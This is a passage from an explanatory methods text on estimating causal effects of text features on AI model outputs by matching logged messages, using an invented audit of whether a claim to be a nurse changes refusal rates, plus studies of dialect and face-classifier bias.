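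Labeling errors matter more when the concept is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 medication questions contain the claim to be a nurse. The labeler finds 95 of them but also wrongly marks 1% of the other 9,900, which adds 99 messages. More than half of the 194 messages in the nurse group then lack the claim, and the estimated effect shrinks to about half its true size. The auditor can fix this by reading all 194, which takes an hour or two.

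### Deciding what a pair must share

To choose the attributes, the auditor draws a causal diagram, with an arrow from each cause to its effect, and applies a rule called the backdoor criterion. The attributes must block every path between the concept and the outcome that starts with an arrow pointing into the concept, and they must not include anything the concept affects. Keith, Jensen and O'Connor (2020) explain this rule in *Text and Causal Inference*, a review of studies that used text to control for confounding.

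One path in the nurse audit looks like this:

claim to be a nurse ← being a nurse → kind of question → refusal

This path produced the 14-point gap in the invented log. The log does not record which users are really nurses, but matching on the kind of question blocks the path anyway. Another path runs from being a nurse through clinical vocabulary to refusal, and the auditor has to block it separately.

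The number of turns, which WildChat records, can't be used for matching because the concept can affect it. The length of a conversation depends partly on how the original chatbot answered. For about half of the models that Kireyev could measure precisely, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. If claiming to be a nurse got difficult questions answered, it also made those conversations longer. Matching on length would then pair them with long conversations by users who made no such claim. Those users' questions were probably easier, since they were answered without it, so the matching would hide part of the claim's effect.

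Message length raises a smaller problem of the same kind, since the claim itself adds words. The auditor should count the words without it.

Otherwise, Stuart recommends matching on many attributes, because leaving out a confounder usually does more harm than including something irrelevant. She also warns that methods relying on a few convenient variables, such as demographics, tend to perform poorly. In a chat log, the convenient variables are country and language. But each added attribute makes matches harder to find. In a 1947 study that Stuart cites, 671 treated people and 523 others yielded only 23 pairs that agreed on six categories.

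### Pairing a few messages by hand

Here are six invented messages, all in English and under 20 words. The auditor has labeled each one for drug and kind of question.

| | Message | Drug | Kind of question | Refusals in 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | I'm a nurse. Max paracetamol in 24 h for a 45 kg adult? | paracetamol | dose | 0 |
| B | RN here, night shift. Can I crush extended-release morphine for a patient who can't swallow? | morphine | how to give it | 2 |
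| C | ICU nurse here. How do I set the pump for noradrenaline at 0.1 mcg/kg/min? | noradrenaline | pump setting | not run |
| D | How many paracetamol can my mum have in a day? She only weighs 45 kilos | paracetamol | dose | 1 |
| E | whats the most paracetamol i can take at once | paracetamol | dose | 4 |
| F | My dad can't swallow his slow-release morphine, ok to crush it? | morphine | how to give it | 5 |

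The auditor pairs B with F. C has no match, so the auditor drops it without running the model on it. A could go with D or E, which have the same labels. If the auditor picks D, the two differences are 0 − 0.1 = −0.1 and 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, so the claim appears to lower refusals by 20 percentage points on average. If the auditor picks E, the estimated drop is 35 points.

D is the better match because it also asks about a whole day and a person who weighs 45 kilos. E asks about a single dose and could come from someone at risk, which would give the model a reason to refuse. But D and F come from caregivers, so an auditor who wanted to compare nurses with people who say nothing about themselves would have to drop both, leaving only A and E.

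In general, let Tᵢ be 1 if message xᵢ contains the claim and 0 if it does not, let n₁ be the number of messages with the claim that found a partner, and let Mᵢ be the set of partners for message i. The estimated effect is

(1/n₁) Σ_{i: Tᵢ=1} [ f(xᵢ) − (1/|Mᵢ|) Σ_{j∈Mᵢ} f(xⱼ) ]

The inner sum averages the model's output over the partners to estimate the missing counterfactual. The result is the claim's average effect on messages that contain it, known as the average treatment effect on the treated.

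Keith and colleagues give a version that covers both groups:

(1/n) Σᵢ [ ŷᵢ(1) − ŷᵢ(0) ]

Here ŷᵢ(1) is the model's output on message i if it contains the claim, and the average output on its partners if it does not. ŷᵢ(0) works the other way round. This version also finds a nurse's message for each message from someone else. Nurses and other users ask about different things, so the two estimates differ if the claim matters more for some questions than for others.

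### Exact and coarsened matching

The pairs above come from exact matching, which requires both inputs in a pair to have the same value for every chosen attribute. Wu and colleagues formed their metadata-sampled pairs the same way. Coarsened exact matching first groups values into ranges, so messages of 12 and 17 words both count as "under 20 words".

These methods suit a large log and a short list of attributes with clear categories, and they are easy to explain to a company or a regulator. But five attributes with four values each make 1,024 combinations. If 9,900 messages lack the claim, each combination has fewer than ten candidates on average, and many will have none. Stuart notes that discarding many unmatched cases can bias the result more than accepting slightly imperfect matches would.

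### Propensity scores

A propensity score replaces the list of attributes with one number, the probability that a message with those attributes contains the concept:

e(x) = P(T = 1 | X = x)

The auditor estimates each message's propensity score, the probability that it contains the claim given its other attributes, usually with logistic regression. Messages with the claim are then paired with messages without it that have similar scores. If 30% of messages with a certain combination of drug, length and vocabulary contain the claim, they all get a score of 0.3. Messages with a different combination may also get 0.3, so the two messages in a pair can differ in these attributes. But among messages with the same score, the attributes used to estimate it have the same distribution with and without the claim, which makes the two groups comparable.

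This makes propensity scores useful for estimating an average when there are too many attributes to match exactly, but a poor choice if someone is going to read the pairs. Kireyev shows what can happen when pairs are matched on a single number, in this case a moderation score. "Write a python code to destroy world" was paired with an exam question about a facial nerve because software rated them about equally risky.

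If the auditor estimates the score from the full message, the words "I'm a nurse" will lead the classifier to give nearly every message a score close to 0 or 1. Hardly any nurse's message will then have a partner with a similar score. When Gat and colleagues matched on a score that a classifier had estimated from the text, their matches did no better than randomly chosen partners. The auditor should estimate the score from the metadata, or from a copy of the text without the claim.

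### Similarity of text embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists a and b point in the same direction:

s(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Embeddings can pick up features that nobody labeled. In the example above, they would probably place A closer to D than to E. They suit an auditor who has a large log but little metadata.

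Kireyev used matched pairs to study whether users leave after a refusal, comparing conversations in which a chatbot refused with others in which it answered a nearly identical prompt. For the open model Vicuna-13b, there were 537 refusals among 2,207 risky conversations. Requiring a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 and almost equal moderation scores left 61 pairs. Some pairs had identical prompts. Another, with a similarity of 0.90, matched a request for something bad to say when "cursing at neighbors" with one for something harmful to say when "destroying someone else's house". A model could reasonably treat those two requests differently. An embedding might also barely distinguish 5 mg of morphine from 500 mg.

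The claim also affects the embedding, moving a nurse's message closer to others that mention wards and patients. The auditor can remove the claim from a copy of the message, compute the embedding from the copy, and still give the model the original.

Older ways of representing text as numbers include counting its words and estimating its mix of topics. In *Matching with Text Data*, Mozer, Miratrix and colleagues (2018) combined 26 such representations with five distance measures to match 1,796 Fox News articles with 1,565 from CNN. Of the 130 combinations, 13 produced no pairs, and the others produced between 41 and 1,605 each. Together they produced 30,647 different pairs, but 23,737 of these each appeared under only one combination. The choice of method therefore largely determines which texts an auditor compares.

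Mozer and colleagues recommend representing texts with as much of their original wording as possible when the aim is a nearly exact match, since texts matched on topics alone may share only a topic. In the nurse audit, a topic model might group all questions about painkillers together, while word counts would separate questions about paracetamol from those about morphine.

Matching on long lists of numbers can also bias the results. *Asymptotics of Caliper Matching Estimators for Average Treatment Effects* (2023) recounts earlier work showing that nearest-neighbor matching is unbiased only on a single number, such as a propensity score. Combining methods helps in practice. The auditor can require the same drug and kind of question, then use embeddings to choose among the remaining candidates.

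### A similarity measure trained for the purpose

A general embedding does not separate the differences that matter for an audit from those that don't. Gat and colleagues trained one that does, using four sets of examples for each text. For the review "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter", where the intended change is from bad service to good, the sets contain texts like these.

| Set | Example | What it teaches |
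|---|---|---|
| Correct edits | Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter. | Only the service changes |
| Valid matches | A cozy atmosphere with great pizza and service. | A different meal, but the other labels agree |
| Wrong edits | Excellent lobster and rude waiter. | The edit removed the decor instead of changing the service |
| Invalid matches | Too expensive for a loud chaos with bland food. | Other labels differ as well |

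ChatGPT writes both the correct and the wrong edits, while the matches are real reviews. To sort the matches into valid and invalid, the researchers train small classifiers on labeled reviews to predict what each reviewer says about the food, service, ambiance and noise. They also use these classifiers to remove supposedly correct edits that changed something else as well.

The next step is to train an encoder, the network that turns a text into an embedding, with a contrastive loss. This is a penalty that falls as the text x moves closer to a preferred set P and away from a less preferred set N:

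L(x, P, N) = −log [ Σ_{p∈P} e^{s(x,p)/τ} / ( Σ_{p∈P} e^{s(x,p)/τ} + Σ_{q∈N} e^{s(x,q)/τ} ) ]

Here s is the cosine similarity of the embeddings, and τ sets how strongly small differences in similarity affect the loss. Suppose τ is 0.1 and each set contains one text. The loss is 0.13 if the preferred text has a similarity of 0.9 and the other has 0.7, but 2.13 if the similarities are swapped, so training pushes the encoder to give the preferred text the higher similarity.

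The full loss adds up six such terms, one for each pair of sets. They teach the encoder to rank correct edits first, then valid matches, then wrong edits, then invalid matches. Wrong edits are important because they share most of their words with the original. When Gat and colleagues left them out, the encoder learned to prefer them to valid matches.

Once trained, the encoder searches only real reviews. Because the candidates include no edits, it should pick a valid match, preferably one that also resembles the original in style. The model under audit never sees ChatGPT's rewrites, so they cannot leave traces in its inputs. Gat and colleagues report that matching is up to 1,000 times faster than having a language model write an edit for each text. Matching also avoids sending private messages to an outside company during the audit, although preparing the training edits may still require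 this.

For message B in the nurse audit, a correct edit would delete "RN here, night shift", and F would be a valid match. A wrong edit would keep that phrase but replace morphine with paracetamol, and an invalid match might be a question about hay fever tablets. This preparation is useful mainly to an auditor who will test the same concept on many models, since the encoder is specific to the concept but not to the model.

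### How many partners, and how close

If there are several good candidates, the auditor can average over the K closest, which Gat and colleagues call top-K matching. For example, averaging over D and E gives a refusal rate of 0.25, compared with A's rate of zero. Using more partners reduces the influence of any one odd message, but each added partner is a worse match than the one before. Gat and colleagues used ten. With their trained encoder, the error was lowest at around 20 partners, and by 100 it had risen back to its level with one partner. Their pool held only about 730 reviews, so a larger log might support more partners.

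If several nurses ask about crushing morphine and F is the only good partner, the auditor can use F for all of them or find worse partners for most. Stuart says reuse often reduces bias, but recommends checking how often each text appears, because a few messages may determine the result. Without reuse, the order of matching matters, since the best partner for a later message may already be paired with an earlier one. Optimal matching avoids this by minimizing the total distance over all pairs. According to research Stuart cites, it picks about the same partners as matching messages one at a time, but assigns them better.

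A caliper is the largest distance at which two messages still count as a match. For propensity scores, a common suggestion is a quarter of a standard deviation of the score's log-odds. A tight caliper gives closer but fewer pairs, and the estimate applies only to messages that have a close match. Stuart also recommends fitting a regression to the matched data to correct for small remaining differences, such as one group's messages being slightly longer.

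The auditor must also decide whether to allow pairs in which both messages come from the same person. In Kireyev's largest WildChat samples, 77–84% of the embedding-matched pairs had both messages from the same IP address. If a nurse mentions the job in a message on Monday but not in one on Tuesday, the two messages make an excellent pair because the vocabulary and writing style stay the same. But some users may add a claim only after a refusal. Those pairs resemble edits the user made for their own purposes, and they over-represent questions the original chatbot tended to refuse.

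### Repeated runs and standard errors

Most chatbots choose their words partly at random, so a single response is weak evidence of how often the model refuses. In Kireyev's data, the same prompt appeared in ten conversations with one version of GPT-4, which refused nine times and complied once.

Running each message more than once makes the estimated effect more precise, but only up to a point. Suppose an auditor has 50 independent pairs, the model refuses each message about 20% of the time, and the true difference in refusal rate between the two messages in a pair has a standard deviation of 30 percentage points across pairs. With one run per message, the standard error of the average effect is 9.1 points. Ten runs reduce it to 4.9 points, but a hundred runs reduce it only to 4.3, because the remaining uncertainty comes mostly from differences between pairs, which can be averaged out only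 by adding more pairs.

Pairs are also often not independent. Zhao and colleagues found 3,903 copies of one circulating jailbreak prompt, sent by only 211 users. An auditor who matched every copy would have thousands of pairs but little more information than one copy provides. In one of Kireyev's GPT-3.5 samples, accounting for repeated users made the standard error 6.55 times larger, and an apparently significant effect became indistinguishable from zero.

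The usual remedy is to put pairs that share an author into one group. If the auditor reuses messages, pairs that share a message belong together too. With dᵢ as the difference for pair i, d̄ as the average over all n pairs, and g as a group, an approximate standard error is

SE = (1/n) √( Σ_g [ Σ_{i∈g} (dᵢ − d̄) ]² )

If the errors for all the pairs in a group have the same sign, they add up before squaring, which makes the standard error larger. The formula is reliable only when there are many groups.

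Hashed IP addresses identify users only roughly. A university may share one address, and Zhao and colleagues saw some users' addresses change mid-conversation. To remove likely shared networks, *Adopt ≠ Adapt* excluded addresses linked to more than three countries, states or languages, or to more than 161 conversations. For LMSYS-Chat-1M, which has no user identifiers, Kireyev grouped nearly identical prompts instead.

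Even a correctly grouped standard error does not account for the bias from imperfect matches. In simulations for *Propensity Score Propagation* (2026), confidence intervals after inexact matching contained the true effect less often than they should have, even though the matched groups passed the usual checks. An auditor should therefore treat the calculated interval as a minimum estimate of the uncertainty.

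## Text features that the metadata leave out

Matching makes two groups of messages alike only in the features the auditor recorded. Suppose the auditor paired nurses' messages with other users' messages on drug, kind of question, length and language. "What is the maximum daily dose of morphine?" and "How much morphine before it gets dangerous?" then count as a match because both are short English questions about a dose of morphine, but a cautious model may still treat the second as riskier.

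Say the model refuses 50% of messages with such high-risk wording and 10% of all others, whoever asks. High-risk wording appears in 20% of the nurses' messages and 40% of their partners' messages. The refusal rates are

nurses: 0.20 × 0.50 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 18%

partners: 0.40 × 0.50 + 0.60 × 0.10 = 26%

Suppose a model refuses prompts that claim to come from a nurse 8 percentage points less often than matched prompts without the claim, entirely because the two groups are worded differently. If the metadata don't record wording, the auditor would report that the claim lowers refusals by that amount, even though it has no effect.

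### Effect times imbalance

The size of this error follows a simple formula. Let τ be the claim's true effect on the refusal rate and γ the effect of high-risk wording. Let p₁ be the share of nurses' messages with high-risk wording and p₀ the share among their partners. If a is the refusal rate with neither feature, the nurses' average is a + τ + γp₁ and the partners' average is a + γp₀. Subtracting gives

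estimate = τ + γ(p₁ − p₀)

The bias is the hidden feature's effect, γ, times its imbalance between the groups. Here the bias is 0.40 × (0.20 − 0.40) = −0.08. If the model reacts to high-risk wording differently when the claim is present, γ is the wording's effect in messages without the claim, because the partners stand in for what the nurses would have written without it.

Collecting more data won't remove the spurious 8-point gap. With one run per message and independent pairs, the standard error of the estimate is 5.8 points for 100 pairs and 0.6 points for 10,000, so the gap could look like noise in the small audit but would look almost certainly real in the large one.

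A hidden feature can also mask a real effect. If the claim did lower refusals by 8 points, but high-risk wording appeared in 40% of nurses' messages and 20% of the others, the estimated effect would be zero.

The formula also applies to edited pairs. Both versions of a message normally have the same hidden features, so the imbalance is zero. But if the rewriter tidies the spelling of every message, the imbalance in spelling is 1.

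Recording a broad topic may not remove the bias. Feder and colleagues imagine an auditor testing whether positive adjectives influence a classifier that rates the sentiment of news articles. A liberal commentator may choose different adjectives for conservative politicians than for liberal ones. Comparing articles with and without positive adjectives would then partly measure the effect of the politician, even if the articles were matched on the topic "politics".

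### When matching ranks effects correctly

An auditor may not need the exact size of an effect. It may be enough to know whether claiming to be a nurse matters more than being polite. Gat and colleagues call an explanation method order-faithful if it ranks effects correctly. For two changes of concept, C₁ and C₂, and a method that gives each a score S, this means

E[S(C₁)] > E[S(C₂)] exactly when CaCE(C₁) > CaCE(C₂)

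The scores are averages over many possible datasets, so an order-faithful method can still get the order wrong in one small audit. Experiments with known effects can measure how often this happens in practice.

Gat and colleagues prove that methods based on approximated counterfactuals are always order-faithful. They define an approximated counterfactual as a text x̃ for which

f(x̃) = f(x′) + ε, with E[ε] = 0

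where x′ is the true counterfactual and ε is the approximation error. The proof is short. The errors vanish when averaged over all inputs, which leaves the true causal concept effect. Scores that equal the true effects on average must also rank them correctly.

The method assumes that the errors average zero, which is false when the metadata omit a confounder. In the example, the model would refuse 18% of the nurses' messages if they lacked the claim, but it refuses 26% of the partners' messages, so the error averages 8 points. The claim has no effect on refusals, yet it will appear to lower them by 8 points. If politeness truly lowers refusals by 5 points and the auditor measures that correctly, the claim will wrongly appear to have the larger effect. Averaging over more partners per message reduces the variance of the error ε but doesn't change its mean.

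The ranking of two effects is still correct if the biases in their estimates are equal, or differ by less than the true effects do.

The other half of the theorem concerns methods that use only the observed inputs, outputs and concept labels. For any process that generates such data, Gat and colleagues construct a slightly different process and a different model for which the observations look the same but the order of two effects is reversed. They add an unobserved confounder that always accompanies the concept, and give the model one new term for the concept and one for the confounder. These terms cancel in all the natural data, but not when someone changes the concept alone.

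Matching also computes its estimate from observed texts, outputs and labels, so text features missing from the metadata can bias it too. The estimate is order-faithful if its errors average zero, but the auditor cannot establish this from the log alone. The auditor also needs an argument about how people came to write the messages, or evidence from outside the log, such as the model's responses to a few edited messages.

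The same problem affects comparisons between models. If the auditor runs one set of pairs on several models, the imbalance stays the same, but the feature affects each model differently. Suppose a second model refuses 15% of high-risk wordings and 10% of the rest. Its bias is 0.05 × 0.20, or 1 percentage point. The first model then appears to respond eight times as strongly as the second to a user's claim to be a nurse, although neither model responds to that claim.

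### Labels that are wrong

An auditor can also label the hidden feature and match on it, but this removes all the confounding only if the labels are correct.

Suppose a language model labels each message for high-risk wording, marking 80% of the high-risk messages and wrongly marking 10% of the rest. It marks 24% of the nurses' messages, so after matching, 24% of their partners' messages are also marked. Yet 20% of the nurses' messages are high-risk, compared with 30% of their partners' messages, because a marked message from the other users is more likely to be high-risk than a marked message from a nurse. The bias is 0.40 × (0.20 − 0.30), or −4 points, which is half of what it was without the label.

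Labeling errors that depend on the concept can distort the estimate more. A labeler may judge the same question less risky when the message includes "I'm a nurse." Suppose it labels other users' messages perfectly but misses half of the nurses' high-risk ones. It then marks 10% of the nurses' messages as high-risk, and matching selects a comparison group in which only 10% of messages are high-risk. The model refuses 18% of the nurses' messages and 14% of the comparison messages, so the claim now appears to *raise* refusals by 4 points.

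The auditor can reduce this risk by deleting the claim from the copy the labeler sees. The auditor can also have people check a few hundred labels in each group separately, since a single accuracy figure for the whole log would not show that the errors differ between nurses and others.

Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, took a similar precaution with images when they tested software that classifies faces by gender. They paid people to label skin tone, hair length and other attributes, and collected five judgments of each attribute for each image. A trained classifier could have supplied the labels cheaply, but it might have learned the same correlations between attributes that they were trying to remove.

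### Matching on something the concept changes

Adding labels does not always help, because some features are consequences of the concept. In *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments* (2023), Fong and Grimmer give the example of a political advertisement that attacks an opponent. Its tone will usually be negative, but they regard the tone as a result of the attack and advise against adjusting for it.

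In the nurse audit, people who mention their job may also write in a more clipped, professional tone. Suppose the same nurses would use this tone in 70% of their messages when they mention their job and in 30% when they don't. Suppose also that the tone lowers the refusal rate by 5 points and that mentioning the job directly lowers it by another 4. The total effect of mentioning the job is then 4 + (0.70 − 0.30) × 5 = 6 points, but an auditor who matches on tone will find only the direct effect of 4 points.

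The missing 2 points are again an effect times an imbalance. A mediator can produce the same product, so it is easy to confuse with a confounder. If professional tone is 40 points more common among nurses, the auditor cannot tell from the log whether mentioning the job caused the difference, which would make tone a mediator, or being a nurse did, which would make it a confounder. The auditor has to decide from the causal diagram.

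In logged conversations, the original chatbot's earlier replies are a less obvious mediator. Suppose a user mentions being a nurse in the first message, gets a detailed answer and then asks a follow-up question. If the auditor reruns the follow-up with the conversation so far, the model under audit receives that detailed answer as context and may continue in the same way. Part of the effect of claiming to be a nurse then passes through the old reply. Matching on whether the first reply was an answer or a refusal removes that part.

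Comparing only conversations that began with an answer can also create a new imbalance. Suppose 30% of the opening questions are high-risk in both groups. The original chatbot refused 20% of the high-risk questions that came with the claim and 60% of those without it, and answered everything else. Among the conversations that began with an answer, 26% of those with the claim are then high-risk, against 15% of those without. If high-risk conversations are refused 40 percentage points more often, this difference adds over 4 points to the nurses' refusal rate and hides some of the claim's benefit.

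Replies from *before* the claim can be confounders, so the auditor should match on them. For example, a user who is refused and then writes "but I'm a nurse" has added the claim because of the refusal. The simplest way to avoid sorting replies into those before and after the claim is to use only conversations in which the claim, if there is one, comes in the first message, and to rerun only that message.

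### What the concept is when features come bundled

The claim and the wording are harder to separate in real messages than in the example so far. In one message, a nurse may state their job, use drug abbreviations, give a dose per kilogram, mention a ward and a patient, and give no reason for asking.

Fong and Grimmer developed a theory for such cases in political science, where researchers show people texts and measure their responses. They call a feature like negativity a latent treatment: nobody can change it directly, only by changing the text. A codebook function g reads a text and returns Z = 1 if the feature is present and Z = 0 if not. All the other features that affect the response are unmeasured treatments, B. The average effect they want is

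ATE = Σ_b ( E[Y(1, b)] − E[Y(0, b)] ) · Pr(B = b)

where Y(z, b) is the response to a text with Z = z and B = b. This compares texts with and without the feature while holding the rest fixed, then averages over everything else that the texts contain.

The difference in average response between the two groups of texts equals this effect if the unmeasured features are independent of the measured ones or do not affect the response. Any bias is the product of the unmeasured features' effect and their imbalance between the groups, so it is zero if either is zero. Randomly assigning readers to texts guarantees neither condition, because it balances the readers but not the texts' other features. Running every message on the same model does not guarantee them either, because the messages can still differ in unmeasured features.

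They illustrate this with invented figures. Negative advertisements lower turnout by 5 points when they focus on policy and by 11 when they don't. Half of all advertisements focus on policy, so the average effect is −8 points. But 75% of the negative advertisements focus on policy, compared with a third of the others, and policy advertisements are associated with lower turnout whether or not they are negative. The difference in turnout between negative and other advertisements is −10.7 points. The formula above splits this into an average effect of −6.5 points for the negative advertisements and a bias of −4.2 points.

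Edited texts can have the same defect, which Fong and Grimmer call aliasing. One experiment compared an ethnic appeal to vote with a control text that encouraged people to recycle. Only the appeal mentioned voting or the month of the election, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the ethnic content. Fong and Grimmer reviewed 29 survey experiments published in two leading political science journals from 2015 to 2019. They judged that 66% had a possible problem of this kind. They also found that 97% used a single text for each condition.

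Since every confounder is somewhere in the text, a researcher can always look for one more, but no one can rule out every conceivable feature, so the search needs a stopping point. Some features are not worth adjusting for. For example, flipping the label "claims to be a nurse" for a random 20% of messages in each group produces a "feature" that correlates with the claim and, if the claim has an effect, with refusals as well, but adjusting for it would be pointless. Fong and Grimmer therefore tell researchers to look for features that are conceptually distinct from the treatment, common, and plausibly related to the outcome. A feature found in 2% of one group and none of the other cannot create a bias of more than 2 percentage points, even if it turns every answer into a refusal.

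If two features can't be separated, the auditor can redefine the treatment to include both. In the nurse audit, the treatment could become "a message typical of self-described nurses". It then includes high-risk wording, and the 8-point gap correctly estimates how differently the model treats the two groups' messages. A hospital may want to know this before buying the chatbot. But the gap doesn't show what would happen if other users started claiming to be nurses, and it may change if different nurses use the product. The auditor should choose the definition before running the model, because afterwards the auditor could call almost any confounder part of the treatment.

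### Tweets in two dialects

Dialect is a bundled concept of this kind. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested how language models judge people who write in African American English. The researchers adapted a method from sociolinguistics in which listeners hear recordings in two dialects and rate the speakers. They put tweets into prompts that never mentioned race, such as "A person who says … tends to be", and compared the probabilities the models gave to different continuations.

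The researchers ran the experiment with two sets of text. The first consisted of edited pairs, made by translating 2,019 tweets from African American English into standard American English. For example, "cus they be feelin too real" became "because they feel too real". The second was a random sample of 2,000 tweets in the two dialects. The researchers did not match these tweets on topic or anything else, so they were comparing whole groups rather than matched natural pairs.

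In one task, the models decided whether to convict a defendant, and in another, whether to sentence a murderer to death. In both, the defendant's only statement was a tweet. The rates below are pooled across all the models tested.

| Decision | Texts | African American English | Standard English | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction | Translated pairs | 67.6% | 59.1% | 8.5 |
| Conviction | Natural tweets | 70.9% | 68.2% | 2.7 |
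| Death sentence | Translated pairs | 27.3% | 24.3% | 3.0 |
| Death sentence | Natural tweets | 28.4% | 19.9% | 8.5 |

Decisions are harsher for African American English with both translated pairs and natural tweets, and Hofmann and colleagues call the results consistent. But the size of the gap depends on the kind of text, so an auditor with only one kind would have reported a very different effect. The gap in convictions is about three times as large with translated pairs, and the gap in death sentences is almost three times as large with natural tweets.

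Most of the disagreement comes from the standard English texts, whose conviction rate differs by 9.1 points between the two sets, compared with 3.3 points for the African American English texts. The figures can't distinguish between two possible explanations: people who tweet in standard English may write about different things, or a translated tweet may not read like anything a person would post.

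The adjectives that the models associated with African American English also depended on the texts, especially for GPT-3.5. For GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, scores for 37 adjectives correlated at 0.70 to 0.83 between the translated pairs and the natural tweets. For GPT-3.5 the correlation was only 0.19, mainly because the model associated African American English with words like "musical" and "artistic" in the translated pairs but not in the tweets.

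Hofmann and colleagues argue that the two comparisons measure different things. Comparing tweets with their translations isolates grammar and vocabulary. But dialect and topic are linked in real life, so removing topic differences could understate the harm to the dialect's speakers. The natural tweets showed a larger gap than the translated pairs for death sentences but a smaller one for convictions, so the controlled comparison does not always give the smaller estimate.

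They also tested eight features of the dialect separately, in short constructed phrases, and each one evoked negative stereotypes on average. The habitual "be", as in "she be drinking", had the strongest association (0.111), and dropping the verb ending, as in "she sing", had the weakest (0.013). This is good evidence that the grammar itself matters, at least for the three older models used in that test.

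Those models are long out of date, but later audits have found similar bias with other paired texts. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested reward models on both machine-translated and human-written African American English. On average, the models' scores matched human preferences 4% less often for these texts than for mainstream English. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), models rated the writers of tweets in African American English as less intelligent and less polite than the writers of equivalent tweets in standard English. Naming the dialect in the prompt increased the bias, contrary to earlier findings.

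Two other studies looked at whether content or translation could explain such results. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) reports nearly the same bias for texts about biography and geography, but all the texts came from Wikipedia and covered a much narrower range of topics than Twitter does. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested the effect of translation more directly. The researchers translated posts back into the dialect and kept only those for which a model gave the original and the back-translation the same sentiment label. Between 82% and 95% of the disagreement between dialects remained, and depending on the model, 13% to 48% of these posts still got a different label in standard English. Translation errors therefore explain only a small part of the bias in that task. The check does not show how natural tweets on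 different subjects would compare.

### Real and synthesized faces

The two kinds of input led to different estimates of an effect's size in the dialect audit, and to different conclusions about an effect's cause in the face audit by Balakrishnan and colleagues.

An earlier study tested commercial gender classifiers on portraits of members of parliament from Scandinavian and African countries. The systems made by far the most errors on dark-skinned women. Balakrishnan and colleagues trained two classifiers and found the same pattern on their copy of the dataset. Skin tone therefore appears to affect the classifiers, at least for women.

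They then generated 1,000 sets of eight artificial faces. Each set covered every combination of light or dark skin, shorter or longer hair, and male or female appearance, with the rest of the face kept as constant as possible. They discarded images that looked fake or that annotators found ambiguous, then removed those of children and teenagers, which left 5,335 images.

On these faces, changing the skin tone had no consistent effect on errors. The classifiers made more mistakes when a woman's hair was short, and age and facial hair also had clear effects. In the parliamentary portraits, hardly any light-skinned women had short hair, so short hair and dark skin went together. Balakrishnan and colleagues conclude that skin tone probably looked important because the earlier comparison had not controlled for hair length.

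A developer who attributes the errors to skin tone would add more pictures of dark-skinned women to the training data, while one who attributes them to hair length would add short-haired women and long-haired men of every skin tone. Under either explanation, the classifiers failed more often on the dark-skinned women in the portraits, and an auditor who only wanted to know which group had more errors would have been right to report that.

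Balakrishnan and colleagues ran the artificial faces only on their own two classifiers, so the experiment does not clear the commercial systems. It also does not show that matched photographs would have failed. The portraits had labels for gender and skin tone, but the original comparison did not match on hair, and there were so few short-haired, light-skinned women that few matches would have been possible.

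Balakrishnan and colleagues used artificial faces, which also changed in ways the researchers had not intended. When the generator lengthened a man's hair, it often added a beard. The annotators had recorded facial hair, so the researchers could adjust for it. The generator also tended to add earrings when it changed a dark-skinned man into a dark-skinned woman. The earrings may have made those women easier to classify and so hidden an effect of skin tone. The researchers noticed this only after they had collected the annotations, which did not cover earrings.

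*Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (2023) later extended the approach from classifying a face to deciding whether two pictures show the same person. It used 48,000 pairs of synthetic images and 555,000 human judgments. Some of these judgments were about whether each pair looked like the same person, because a synthetic face has no true identity to check against.

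## Inputs that have no match

Each hidden feature that an auditor labels and adds to the matching criteria makes the pairs more alike but leaves more inputs without a match.

### The overlap condition

In terms of the propensity score e(x), the share of messages with attributes x that contain the claim, overlap means that

0 < e(x) < 1 for every x that occurs

If e(x) is 1, everyone who writes that kind of message claims to be a nurse, and there is nothing to compare it with. If e(x) is 0.99, comparison messages exist, but there is only one for every 99 nurses' messages. Statisticians therefore often assume strict overlap, which keeps the score a fixed distance η from both ends:

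η ≤ e(x) ≤ 1 − η

D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates*, note that estimating the average effect on the treated requires only the upper limit on the probability of treatment. An auditor who wants to know how the claim affects the model's responses to nurses' own messages needs a match for each of those messages, and can ignore kinds of message that nurses never send.

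Overlap can fail because a combination of features never occurs. "As a nurse, can I give this without a doctor's order?" has no counterpart from someone who doesn't mention the job, and a larger log won't contain one. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) mentions a philosophical difficulty with counterfactual outcomes in such cases. The difficulty is clear in this example because the question makes little sense without the claim to be a nurse.

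Other combinations are just rare. Some people do ask about infusion pumps without giving their profession, but a sample of 2,000 messages may include none of theirs. Filtering can also create gaps in a dataset. For example, if WildChat's toxicity filter was more lenient toward self-described nurses, the dataset may include their questions about lethal doses but not the matching questions from other people.

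### Counting the unmatched inputs

Suppose the log has 2,000 candidate messages without the claim, and the auditor matches exactly on k yes-or-no attributes. These attributes have 2^k possible combinations. If every candidate is equally likely to have any of them, one candidate fails to match a given nurse's message with probability 1 − 1/2^k. All 2,000 fail with probability

(1 − 1/2^k)^2000

| Attributes | Combinations | Candidates per combination | Nurses' messages without a match |
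|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 256 | 7.8 | 0.04% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 2.0 | 14% |
| 12 | 4,096 | 0.49 | 61% |
| 14 | 16,384 | 0.12 | 89% |
| 16 | 65,536 | 0.03 | 97% |

Matching on just four properties of a message can be equivalent to matching on twelve yes-or-no attributes. The drug, from a list of 64, counts as six, and the kind of question, length and language, with four values each, count as two each. To find a match for 95% of nurses' messages, the auditor would need about 12,300 candidates to match on 12 yes-or-no attributes and 196,000 to match on 16.

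Real messages don't spread evenly across combinations of attributes, which can help or hurt matching. Suppose each of the 12 attributes is independent of the others and appears in only 10% of messages, whether or not they contain the claim. Most messages then have few or none of the attributes, and the unmatched share falls from 61% to 6%. The messages left unmatched are the unusual ones, since almost every message with up to two of the attributes has a match, but more than half of those with three or more do not.

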